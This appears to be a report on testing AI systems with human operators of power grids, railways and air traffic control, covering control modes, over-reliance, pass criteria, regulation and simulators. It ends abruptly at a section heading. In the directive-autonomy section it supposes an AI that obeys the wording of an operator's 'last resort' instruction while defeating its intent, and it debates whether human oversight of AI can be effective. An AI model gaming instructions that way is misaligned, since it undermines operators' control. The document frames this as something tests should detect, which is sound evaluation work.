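# Testing AI Control Modes with Human Operators of Critical Infrastructure

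## Control rooms, operators and the three control modes

In a control room, trained operators monitor and steer a system too large to see directly, such as a power grid, a railway network, a region of airspace or a chemical plant. Screens show them measurements, alarms and forecasts, and they act by switching equipment remotely, changing a schedule or giving instructions to people elsewhere. By the early 1990s, grid operators already had advice from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. Newer AI systems learn from data and in simulators. They can propose whole courses of action, and some designs let them carry out those actions.

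How well such a system works depends partly on its operator, so developers need human-in-the-loop tests, in which real people do the operating task with the running system. These tests must examine different things depending on the control mode, which is the fixed division of observing, deciding and acting between the operator and the AI. An AI that only advises can fail by misleading the operator, while one that acts by itself can also leave the operator unable to step in when the AI stops working.

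### Three decisions and what they share

A power line that carries too much current heats up and expands, and if nobody intervenes it disconnects automatically. Its current then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of such failures can black out a large area. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists several remedies for an operator who sees an overload coming, including rerouting the flow by changing how lines connect, altering the output of power stations, limiting consumption by a few percent and using batteries. Operators mostly search for a remedy by hand. They think of one from experience, try it in a simulation, and try another if it fails. Switching a line is quick, while starting up a power station can take hours, so the slow remedies are the first to become unavailable as time runs short.

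A train dispatcher tries to keep trains on a timetable. When a breakdown or slow boarding delays a train, the dispatcher can change its speed, its route, its platform or the order in which trains pass a junction, and in an emergency has minutes to decide. In a dense network, every change holds up or frees other trains further along. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways operate more than 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals, and that the German network carries over 40,000 train journeys a day. Dispatchers have software to help them, but they still reschedule trains mainly by hand.

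Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each with its own controllers. When a sector has more traffic than its controllers can handle, a supervisor splits it horizontally, vertically or both ways, if there are staff for the new sector. When traffic thins out, the supervisor merges sectors again. The supervisor has an hour or two of warning when a planned military exercise closes part of the airspace, but only minutes when a controller falls ill. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the information for deciding whether to split or merge sectors is scattered over several platforms, and that the supervisor has no integrated tool to help.

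The same researchers held a workshop with two grid operators (RTE of France and TenneT), the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air navigation service, and found that the decisions were much more alike than the infrastructures. The number of possible actions is very large. In Grid2Op, a grid simulator used for research, an AI can choose among more than 65,000 separate actions, and in the railway simulator Flatland the number grows exponentially with the number of trains. Forecasts of weather, demand and repair times are uncertain. The aims also conflict. A grid operator wants a safe margin on every line but also wants to keep wind and solar power flowing, and a supervisor who lets more aircraft into a sector gains capacity but gives its controllers more work. Several people usually influence the outcome, even where one of them makes the final decision.

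Mussi and colleagues express the deadline for a decision as the "last time to decide", which is the moment by which the effect is needed minus the time the action takes to work. Each remedy for a problem therefore has its own deadline, and even an excellent recommendation is useless if it arrives later.

The similarity is limited because railway signalling works independently of rescheduling, so a poor rescheduling decision delays trains but doesn't put them on a collision course. Grid operators have no comparable safeguard against every consequence of choosing the wrong remedy, which is one reason to be careful about applying test results from one kind of control room to another.

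### Who observes, who decides, who acts

The division into three modes comes from *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). This report uses different names for the modes, and the table gives both sets.

| Control mode | Name in the framework | Who observes | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | AI-assisted full human control | The AI gathers and combines information for the operator | The operator, sometimes from options that the AI proposes | The operator |
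| Co-learning | Joint human-AI decision-making | Both | Both, each able to decide independently | Both |
| Directive autonomy | Full AI-based control | The AI, while the operator supervises | The AI, within goals and limits that the operator sets | The AI; the operator after taking control back |

In AI-assisted human control, the AI can direct the operator's attention to important signals, work out what they imply and even choose a preferred decision. Only the operator can take action on the grid.

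Co-learning requires communication in both directions, because the AI and the operator can each act on the same network and need to know what the other is doing. The AI adapts to the operator's choices, and the operator learns remedies and warning signs from the AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that, for this learning to work, the AI may have to hold back from acting and instead give specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify. Over a single afternoon, this can look exactly like AI-assisted human control. Observers can tell the two modes apart only over time, by checking whether the AI and the operator each change their behaviour because of the other.

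In the framework's "full AI-based control" mode, an operator still directs the AI. The AI supplies autonomous primitives, which are simple functions that the operator can understand without knowing their inner workings, and the operator combines them to complete a task. Ideally nobody needs to work with their internals, but after a fault the system must be able to fall back to a lower level of automation, down to the finest level of manual control. "Directive autonomy" is a more exact term for this mode, since "full AI-based control" suggests an empty control room.

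Mussi and colleagues give a human-factors reason for keeping the operator in this active role, which they call the "director". People who only watch automation lose vigilance quickly and tire, and over time they lose the skills they no longer use. A director who sets goals and assigns tasks should stay more involved. This argument comes from research on older kinds of automation, and tests are needed to find out whether it holds for AI in a control room.

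Real designs do not always fit one row of the table. The air traffic use case includes "management by consent", in which the AI acts only after a person approves. This falls between the first and third modes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that no single division of tasks suits every domain or situation. A test report should therefore state what the AI could do without human approval, whatever the mode is called.

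### One overloaded line in all three modes

In an invented example, the forecast at 10:00 shows that a line will carry 108% of its permitted current by 14:00. Three remedies would work: switching connections at a nearby substation, which takes ten minutes; lowering a wind farm's output, which takes half an hour; and starting a gas-fired station on the other side of the bottleneck, which takes three hours. The operator would have to decide on these by 13:50, 13:30 and 11:00 respectively.

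*AI-assisted human control.* The AI raises the alert and lists the three remedies with their predicted effect on the line. The operator rules out the switching, knowing that a maintenance crew is working in the substation, which the AI's data doesn't show. After checking in the simulator, the operator orders the cut in wind power. If the operator had missed the alert, the line would still be heading for 108%.

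*Co-learning.* The operator and the AI have both noticed the problem. The operator rejects the switching and tells the AI about the crew, and the AI then ranks such switching lower whenever a crew is on site. Some days later, the AI relieves a similar overload by switching at a substation two stops away. The operator, who had never considered that remedy, tries it in the simulator and begins to use it. After a month, both handle overloads differently than they did at the start.

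*Directive autonomy.* At the start of the shift, the operator tells the AI to keep every line below 95% of its limit, to cut wind power only as a last resort and not to touch the substation where the crew is working. The operator then starts a function that relieves congestion in the northern part of the grid. The AI detects the coming overload, chooses a remedy within those limits, carries it out and reports it. At 12:30 the measurements from the north fail. The AI can no longer act safely, so control returns to the operator, who has to find out what the AI has changed and what remains to be done. The operator can no longer use the gas-fired station, because the deadline for deciding to use it was 11:00.

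The AI is equally good at finding remedies in every version, but the operator's task is very different. In the first version the operator has to judge the AI's advice, and in the last the operator has to take over a situation that the AI has shaped.

### The AI4REALNET project

One European project, AI4REALNET (AI for REAL-world NETwork operation), builds and tests all three modes. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with funding from the European Union and Switzerland. Its coordinator, Bessa of the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, puts its budget at just under €4 million (*AINETUS*, 2026). Network operators and universities work together on six use cases, two for each infrastructure. The power grid cases are an assistant for managing congestion and the transfer of that assistant from simulation to real operation. The railway cases are AI-assisted and automated train rescheduling.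 The air traffic cases are assistants for splitting sectors and for routing traffic around military airspace. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The scenarios are scripted operating situations with a starting state, events and an end. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns that are to produce the results. The framework of the three modes and the workshop on shared decision features both come from this project, so the modes are being tested largely by the people who defined them.

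### Situation awareness, workload, trust and reliance

Five concepts from human factors, the study of people at work with technical systems, recur in all these tests.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the example, it would include knowing that the line is close to its limit, that the loss of a neighbouring line would push it over that limit, and that the wind is picking up.

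Workload is the mental and time demand that a task places on the operator. It is already high in control rooms, where Marot and colleagues describe operators supervising dozens of screens that give few indications of what to do. An AI can lower workload by filtering this information, or raise it by adding another source to check. Low workload doesn't prove that an arrangement is good, since an operator with nothing to do may have stopped following the situation.

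Trust is the operator's expectation that the AI will do its job, together with a willingness to depend on it. Mussi and colleagues say this trust should match what the AI can do, and warn that an operator who trusts the AI too much might not take the manual action that would have saved a congested line.

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice or actions that are wrong. If this continues for months, operators also gradually lose the expertise they need when the system fails, because they have left the thinking to it.

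Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice or actions. It causes less concern than over-reliance because the operator carries on as before, but it can eliminate all the benefit of a good system.

An operator's trust in the AI, which is an attitude, can differ from their reliance on it, which is behaviour. For example, an operator who distrusts the AI may still follow it when there is no time to check. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what operators did with right and wrong advice.

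### Why a good AI score is not enough

Suppose that an AI, tested alone on past overloads, finds a right remedy in 90 cases out of 100. It is tempting to conclude that an operator with this AI will get at least 90 right. A simple piece of bookkeeping shows why that does not follow. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort every case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. From their scheme it follows that

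joint accuracy = AI accuracy + (share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision right) − (share of cases where the AI was right and the final decision wrong).

The first bracket counts the AI's errors that the operator corrected, and the second counts the correct answers that the operator overruled, which is under-reliance. For example, two operators could use the same AI, which is right in 90 of 100 cases. One corrects six of its ten errors and wrongly overrules it three times, for a joint score of 93. The other corrects one error and wrongly overrules it twelve times, for a joint score of 79. The AI's own score is 90 with both operators. The formula simplifies real operation, where several remedies may be acceptable and a correct one can come too late, but these complications only widen the gap between the AI's score and the joint result.

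Experiments in other fields show that the loss is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (0.18 to 0.52). The results varied too much between experiments for these averages to predict what will happen in a particular control room, but they are strong evidence against assuming that a skilled person and a strong AI will do better together than either would alone.

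The loss seems to grow when the AI is the stronger partner. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone, but underperformed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One cause is that people rely too little on the AI. In a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Campagner and colleagues found a different cause in their seven clinical case studies, which they call the dominance trap. When the AI is far more accurate than the person, people correct its mistakes less, and the first bracket in the sum shrinks towards zero. A better AI can then still raise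 the joint score, even as the operator contributes less to it.

A control room operator is there largely for the rare case in which the AI is wrong, and a very good AI gives the operator few such cases to practise on. A test in which the AI is always right therefore can't measure whether the operator notices when the AI is wrong, which is the most important thing to find out.

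## Stating what the test must show

Almost any result will fit a developer's claim that an AI "helps operators." If the operators were no faster, the developer can say that perhaps they felt more confident, and if they made more mistakes, that perhaps the scenarios were unusually hard. To make a claim that can fail, the developer must specify the task, the people who do it, the conditions, a measure and a threshold, and write the claim down before the first session. The claim must also cover the operator and the AI together. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) point out in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system, because the system's effect on safety depends on the people, procedures and other equipment around it.

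### Claims for each control mode

A test of an adviser in AI-assisted human control must support three claims. The first is that safety is no worse than under the baseline, which is usually today's tools without the AI. The second is that performance improves on something the network operator values, such as train delays or the amount of wind power lost. The third is that operators catch wrong advice at a stated rate. This needs to be shown separately because the first two claims can hold without it. For example, an operator who is right in 90 out of 100 cases alone would be right in 98 by accepting everything from an adviser that is right in 98, without catching any of its errors.

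The central claim for co-learning is that the joint performance of the operator and AI improves over the sessions. Operators get better at most new tools just by using them, so the claim should compare these operators with others who spend as many sessions with a version of the AI that doesn't learn. A separate claim is that the operator's own skill doesn't decline. When the testers take the AI away at the end, the operator should do no worse alone than before the first session, within a stated margin. This claim has to name a period, because an operator who keeps their skill over six sessions may still lose it over a year.

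Under directive autonomy, the AI must carry out instructions as the operator meant them. In the earlier example, the operator told the AI to cut wind power "only as a last resort". An AI that treats every remedy above a certain price as unavailable would cut wind power early and still obey the wording. Experienced operators who did not design the system can make this testable by writing down before the run which actions the instruction permits. The claim about faults should set a time limit that starts when the fault begins, and include faults that the AI doesn't report.

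Fallback also needs a time limit. The operator should get control back while there is still time to choose and apply a remedy that works. Timing only how quickly the operator takes the controls would be misleading, because an operator may take them within seconds and find that nothing useful is left to do. In the example, it was already too late to start the gas-fired station when control came back.

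### Pass criteria fixed in advance

A useless AI compared with the baseline on all 62 of AI4REALNET's performance indicators would appear to improve about three of them, if each had an independent 5% chance of a spurious improvement. Anyone who chose the success criteria after seeing the results could write a favourable report based on those three.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks applicants to label every measure in a control room validation as either pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is validated, while diagnostic measures help to explain what went wrong. A grid test might use the same split, with three pass/fail measures and dozens of diagnostic ones, such as eye movements or the number of screens opened.

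The applicant also has to give a basis for each threshold, and the NRC recognises four. A *requirement* comes from engineering analysis, for example of how many minutes pass before an overloaded line disconnects. A *benchmark* is the performance of one existing system that counts as acceptable, and a *norm* draws on many earlier systems. *Expert judgement* comes from specialists in the subject. Norms hardly exist yet for AI in control rooms because there are too few earlier systems. Benchmarks are easy to obtain but can be too lenient. If operators with today's tools miss a fifth of all deadlines, a new system could miss just as many and still pass, so it makes sense to combine a benchmark with a fixed requirement.

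Stroeve and colleagues' framework for aviation is less strict. It rates a design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in each of ten areas, including safety, human factors and efficiency, and allows a tolerable rating to stand because of trade-offs with other areas. This is useful while a design is still changing, but in a final validation, evaluators could accept a mediocre safety result because efficiency improved. Separate pass/fail claims prevent this by requiring the AI to pass on safety regardless of its gains in other areas.

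### Better, or no worse

A *superiority* claim is that the AI condition is better than the baseline, while a *non-inferiority* claim is that it is not worse by more than a fixed margin. The test must usually show superiority on performance, since there is no reason to install an AI that improves nothing. On safety, non-inferiority is often enough if the AI brings a benefit elsewhere.

Take the share of overloads for which the operator chooses a remedy too late, and let

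d = share with the AI − share under the baseline.

A test can only estimate *d*, so analysts report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Superiority requires the whole interval to lie below zero. Non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie below the margin, here 3 percentage points. These invented results show how the two can come apart:

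| Estimate of d (points) | 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior, with a margin of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −6 to −2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | −4 to 5 | No | Not shown |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 | No, worse | Yes |
| 5 | 3.5 to 6.5 | No, worse | No |

The third result is the one that people most often misread. The interval includes zero, so a report could truthfully state that there was "no significant difference in safety". But the same data are compatible with an extra five late remedies in every hundred. A test with a handful of operators will produce this kind of result almost regardless of how safe the AI is, which is why a failure to find harm can't count as a pass. (Later sections deal with the statistics of small groups.)

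In the fourth result, the AI has almost certainly made matters slightly worse, but it still passes the test. If the people responsible for the grid find that unacceptable, they chose too wide a margin.

### Choosing the safety margin

A margin is how much extra harm people would accept in exchange for the AI's benefits. The people responsible for safety should set it, because statistics can't determine it. It helps to convert percentage points into numbers of events.

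Suppose a control room deals with 200 forecast overloads a year and operators currently act too late on 8% of them, or 16. A margin of 3 points would allow six more late remedies a year. If one late remedy in 50 ends with customers losing power, that margin permits about one additional power cut every eight years. A safety board might accept that, or it might insist on a margin of 1 point, which permits one additional cut every 25 years. Other things being equal, a margin one third as wide requires about nine times as many test runs. Planners may therefore be tempted to base the margin on how many operators are available, but a test planned that way may pass without showing anything the safety board wanted to know.

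The example counts late remedies instead of power cuts because power cuts are far too rare to count in a simulator. Any such substitute needs an argument that it leads to the harm, and the "one in 50" is the weakest part of the calculation. Incident records may support it, but they describe operators who worked without the AI.

If each new version of the AI only has to be no more than 3 percentage points worse than the previous one, five updates could raise the share of late remedies from 8% to 23% and still pass every test. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this, as does setting a fixed ceiling on the share of late remedies.

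### A complete claim for a grid adviser

The following example combines the parts for an AI that recommends remedies for overloads. The numbers are invented, and a real network operator would have to justify each one.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Keep all lines within their limits during one-hour scenarios, each with one to three developing overloads |
| Operators | Certified grid operators from the control room that will use the adviser, with at least two years at the desk and the standard training on the adviser; none took part in its design |
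| Conditions | The control room's training simulator with its own grid model; each operator works with the adviser and with today's tools, on matched scenarios in balanced order; one recommendation in five is wrong |
| Safety | The share of overloads with no effective remedy chosen by the last time to decide is less than 3 percentage points above the baseline (whole 95% interval), and no more than 10% in total |
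| Performance | Operators curtail less wind and solar energy than under the baseline (whole 95% interval below zero), with an estimated reduction of at least 10% |
| Wrong advice | Operators reject or correct at least 90% of wrong recommendations before acting on them, and the lower end of the 95% interval is above 80% |
| Decision | The adviser passes only if it meets every threshold |

The wrong recommendations should resemble errors the adviser makes, such as overlooking a maintenance crew, because absurd ones would be too easy to catch. The adviser must also meet every threshold. If any one of the three results were enough, each additional measure would give a poor adviser another chance to pass by luck.

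The claim doesn't cover storms that bring ten overloads at once, another control room with a different grid, or the same operators after a year of good advice. Each would need a separate claim.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main technical demands on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

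These are design requirements, and Article 14 does not require a test with operators. Article 9 does require testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which is close to a pass criterion, but it doesn't require operators to take part. A provider could therefore supply a stop button, clear displays and a warning about automation bias without measuring how often operators catch an error, even though an operator who is well aware of the bias can still accept the wrong remedy on a night shift.

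Article 14 applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include chemical plants. Railways and aviation fall under separate legislation, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Lawmakers are to build corresponding requirements into the rules for each of those sectors.

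The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 9 and 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

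It is unclear whether an AI that advises grid operators counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples alongside its draft guidelines, treats as high-risk an AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. It excludes an AI that predicts outages and warns the control centre so that an operator can switch loads in time. Both systems inform an operator who then decides. The Commission excludes the warning system because it doesn't act by itself, it is only one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage.

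That reasoning overlooks missed warnings. Operators who have received reliable alerts for two years may stop looking for trouble themselves, and a missed alert can then matter a great deal. The exclusion assumes that the operator remains an independent safeguard, which a human-in-the-loop test would have to show.

### EASA's levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority a person keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels. Level 1 is assistance, in which the AI supports a person's perception or decisions. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which the AI can also decide and act while the person directs or supervises it and can override it. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person steps in only when alerted or has no part in the decision. AI-assisted human control belongs to level 1, while directive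 autonomy begins in level 2 and extends into level 3. Co-learning has no level of its own because the scale doesn't consider whether the person or the AI learns.

Stroeve and colleagues summarise EASA's human-factors objectives as covering explanations during operation, teamwork, interfaces, and the management of errors, failures and workload. Most are design objectives. For example, the applicant should design the system to support the user's situation awareness or to make user errors less likely. Applicants would find it difficult to show this convincingly without testing the system with controllers or pilots. But the guidance sets no general pass mark for their performance, so applicants largely have to decide for themselves what to claim.

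There is little precedent to draw on. Stroeve and colleagues write that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms is still in research and development, and that no system with a medium level of automation is in live operation. Their framework, which draws on EASA's guidance, excludes AI that adapts during use, so it offers no method for co-learning.

### Validation of nuclear control rooms

The nuclear industry has the most developed procedure for testing operators and equipment together. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria NRC staff use to review new control rooms and major changes to old ones. In one stage, integrated system validation, crews of operators work through scenarios on a simulator, and the applicant must show that hardware, software, procedures and people together support safe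 operation. The document is guidance for reviewers, not law, but an applicant who ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

Many of its rules make it harder for an applicant to rig the test. Members of the validation team must never have worked on the design. The participants must represent the plant's staff, so they must be licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and the applicant may not pick crews known for good performance. An applicant who submits a test plan for review must include the actual scenarios, measures and criteria, because the NRC rejects plans that only promise to develop them. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design can be accepted.

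The objectives resemble the claims for AI described above. Crews must meet the time and performance criteria for their tasks, maintain effective situation awareness and an acceptable workload, and be able to detect and recover from errors. The sample of tasks includes monitoring important automatic systems and taking manual control from them. A plant's risk analysis assumes that operators will carry out certain actions in an accident, and the validation must check those assumptions. The argument that a grid AI is safe because an operator will catch its mistakes rests on the same kind of assumption, which should be tested too.

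The NRC also asks for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in real operation than it did in the test. Unlike a non-inferiority margin, this one makes the test harder to pass. If a crew has ten minutes to act, an average of nine minutes and fifty seconds is too close to the limit. The NRC doesn't say how large the margin should be, and it leaves applicants to document the statistical and logical basis for their conclusion.

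Under the NRC's criteria, a plant modification needs such a validation if it may change operators' tasks, alter the demands of those tasks, or interact with displays and procedures in ways that could degrade performance. A new AI adviser that proposes remedies would probably meet at least one of these criteria. A minor change with little expected effect on workload or errors may not need validation. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) extends this selective approach to newer reactor designs, with reviews that concentrate on the human actions most important for safety.

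The procedure suits AI-assisted control and directive autonomy better than co-learning. Participants must train until their performance is stable from one trial to the next, but in co-learning the operator and the AI are supposed to keep changing. Testers could freeze the AI at intervals and validate each frozen version, but each result would no longer apply once learning resumed.

### Can people oversee such systems effectively?

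All these rules give people some part in keeping AI safe, but many researchers have long doubted that people can do this. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* described the basic difficulty in 1983, which is that people lose practice but still have to handle whatever the automation can't. Stroeve and colleagues cite a more recent version by Endsley, who argues that the more intelligent an AI is, the more obscure it becomes, and the less able people are to determine its limitations.

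Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, turned this into an argument about law. After examining 41 policies, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies expect of them. The policies can then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and shifting blame to whoever was nominally in charge.

The case for oversight starts from the conditions under which people do it. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An official who processes dozens of algorithmic risk scores a day may lack most of these. A grid operator has years of training, measurements that don't come from the AI, a simulator for checking the AI's advice, and the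 authority to reject it. Mussi and colleagues add that designers can support operators by building transparent AI that helps them assess its limits, and by giving them meaningful tasks, autonomy and timely feedback. On this view, much of the sceptics' evidence concerns badly designed oversight.

Sceptics reasonably reply that a successful test may overstate how well the operator would perform in service. The NRC warns that participants may try to excel because they know someone is observing them. Wrong advice is also much more common in tests than in service. If an AI errs once in a thousand recommendations and an operator sees 20 a day, the operator will see an error about once every 50 days. Catching nine out of ten planted errors in an afternoon is weak evidence that the same operator would catch an error that rare.

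The two sides mostly disagree about what to expect, and less about what to do. Green wants agencies to show empirical evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a defender of oversight in control rooms should be glad to provide it. The evidence will probably differ between control modes. An operator with half an hour to check a recommendation has a realistic chance of catching a mistake. But an AI that switches lines by itself might take a bad action that leads to a disconnection within two minutes. If operators need four minutes to understand what has happened, no amount of training or vigilance will make their oversight effective. The designers then have to prevent such actions by technical means or leave the decision with the operator.

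## Choosing the setting, the operators and the scenarios

Few developers could start with the certified operators and full training simulator required by the example claim for a grid adviser. Each day in that simulator takes operators off the roster, so it would be a waste to use one to find out that an alert is badly worded. It makes more sense to start in a cheap, simplified setting and move to more realistic ones as the system improves.

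### From walkthrough to live use

In a walkthrough, operators talk through a case using mock-ups of the screens, so no working software is needed. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of such workshops for an assistant meant to serve four industries. The grid operators discussed a possible overload on a power line, and the railway operators discussed a passenger who falls ill on a train. They confirmed some planned functions and corrected others. Workshops like these can reveal missing information and unnecessary functions, but they are poor at predicting behaviour, because an operator who promises in a meeting to check the assistant's advice may not do so when three alarms are sounding. The developer can move on once operators can take several cases from alert to action without asking for information missing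 from the design.

A part-task simulation reproduces one job, such as relieving overloads, and omits the rest of the control room. The operator uses running software under time pressure and can handle dozens of overloads in a day. This is the cheapest setting for measuring how operators respond to right and wrong advice, or for comparing two versions of a display. But no phone calls or colleagues asking about tomorrow's maintenance interrupt the operator. If operators miss a third of the wrong recommendations here, they will probably do no better in a busy control room, so the developer should solve that problem before booking the full simulator.

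A full control-room simulator has the real displays, the operators' own network and usually people who play colleagues, field crews or pilots. Testers can find out whether the AI competes with other work for the operator's attention, and whether an operator who takes back control can understand the situation while the telephone rings. They can also stage a blackout or give dangerous advice without hurting anyone. However, a simulator contains only the problems that somebody put into it, so it won't produce a mislabelled switch or late weather file that nobody thought of. A few days of sessions also can't show long-term changes in habits. The system should meet all the pass criteria, including those for rare events, before it receives live data.

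In shadow running, the AI receives live data but its output does not affect operation. Unforeseen problems begin to appear because the data are live. Testers learn how often data go missing, how many false alerts come in a normal week and whether recommendations arrive in time for a decision. If experts judge the output afterwards, testers also learn how often the AI is wrong, although this can take a long time. At 20 recommendations a day, a network operator needs about 150 days without a serious error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand recommendations contains such an error.

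During shadow running, the operators on duty can't see the AI's output, since it might influence them, so testers learn nothing about how they would use it. People are also keeping the network in order, so an AI whose decisions would slowly cause trouble on the network could look excellent, because none of those decisions takes effect. This problem matters most for directive autonomy. Testers can reduce it with a simulation that starts from the live state of the network and lets the AI's actions take effect. Live use becomes defensible once the AI's natural error rate is low enough, the experts can explain the errors that remain, and everyone has agreed who may switch the AI off and when.

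In supervised live use, the AI's output affects the real network under restrictions, such as a second operator at the desk or a short list of permitted actions. The German railway has piloted an AI dispatching assistant, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. Only live use can show how operators behave when a mistake would cut off real customers, and how their habits change over months. But testers can't plant wrong advice on a real grid, and they may wait years for a storm that brings down three lines at once. They should continue the simulator sessions after the AI goes live, and turn each surprise from live operation into a new scenario.

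### Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky

The AI4REALNET project works with three open-source simulators, one for each infrastructure. All three make good part-task simulations, but none is a control room.

The French grid operator RTE developed Grid2Op, which moved in 2025 to LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software (Donnot, *Powering Up Open Innovation*, 2025). Grid2Op's documentation divides it into four parts, which supply production and consumption over time, calculate the power flows, choose an action, and check that action against the rules while imitating the grid's protection equipment. In the version that *HUGO* (2024) describes, a scenario lasts a week and has 2,016 five-minute steps. A line disconnects if its load stays above 100% for three steps in a row. *RL2Grid* (2025) reports that Grid2Op also limits how fast power stations can change their output.

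A person or an AI controlling the grid can reconfigure only one substation per step. *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) says this limit imitates how little a person can do in a given time. After acting on a piece of equipment, the controller must wait before acting on it again. In the competition that *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) presents, for example, the wait is 15 minutes. The controller can try out an action first, but the actual result may differ from the prediction.

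Grid2Op suits fast comparisons between AIs, but an operator would soon notice its gaps. It waits indefinitely for the next action, so an operator test needs a separate clock to create time pressure. Nothing changes between five-minute steps. The operator can't telephone a power station or ask a maintenance crew to finish early. According to Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game*, the simulator replaces any action that breaks a rule with a "do nothing" action. An AI can learn from that, but an operator may believe the switching went through, so the interface has to report the refusal clearly.

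In Flatland, a railway is a rectangular grid of cells, each containing a piece of track such as a straight, a curve or a switch. Each train occupies one cell. At every step the controller tells each train to go ahead, turn left or right, or stop. Random breakdowns hold trains up, and two trains that meet head-on on a single track block each other, because trains can't normally reverse. Flatland models knock-on delays but leaves out signals, braking distances, train lengths, passengers and crews. Dispatchers don't steer trains cell by cell, so a test with them needs an interface that translates decisions such as "let the express go first" into movements.

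Hoekstra and Ellerbroek of Delft University of Technology presented the simulator BlueSky in 2016. Its scenarios are text files of timed commands that create aircraft and change their heading, altitude or speed. BlueSky calculates each flight path from a model of the aircraft type and can warn when two aircraft will come too close. The simulated aircraft normally carry out commands at once, while real pilots answer by radio, take time to react and sometimes mishear. BlueSky mainly simulates aircraft, so anyone testing an assistant for splitting sectors has to add an estimate of how busy the controllers would be.

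### InteractiveAI

These simulators exchange data with software, so a human operator needs a screen to work with them. AI4REALNET uses InteractiveAI for this. The French research institute IRT SystemX developed InteractiveAI with RTE, the railway company SNCF, Dassault Aviation and the telecoms company Orange, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). InteractiveAI grew out of the workshops that Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues describe.

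The simulator sends InteractiveAI the state of the network and any events. Bessa shows a screen with a live view of the network, a timeline of past events, risk notifications, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. In the design by Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, the operator can compare recommendations, apply one or propose another solution. A history module saves what the operator and the assistant did, so testers can reconstruct what was on the screen when the operator made a decision.

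The workshops also settled that the assistant gives recommendations when the operator asks for them. An operator who avoids a wrong remedy because they never asked for advice hasn't caught an error, so the test log must keep "did not ask" separate from "asked and rejected".

In 2024 the designers had not yet evaluated the finished prototype with operators. In February 2026 Bessa planned to bring the grid components together on a computer at RTE that April, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027. InteractiveAI connected to Grid2Op remains a part-task simulation. It replaces the dozens of screens in a control room with one, which is pleasant for the operator but removes much of the distraction that makes real errors easy to miss.

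### A digital twin of UK airspace

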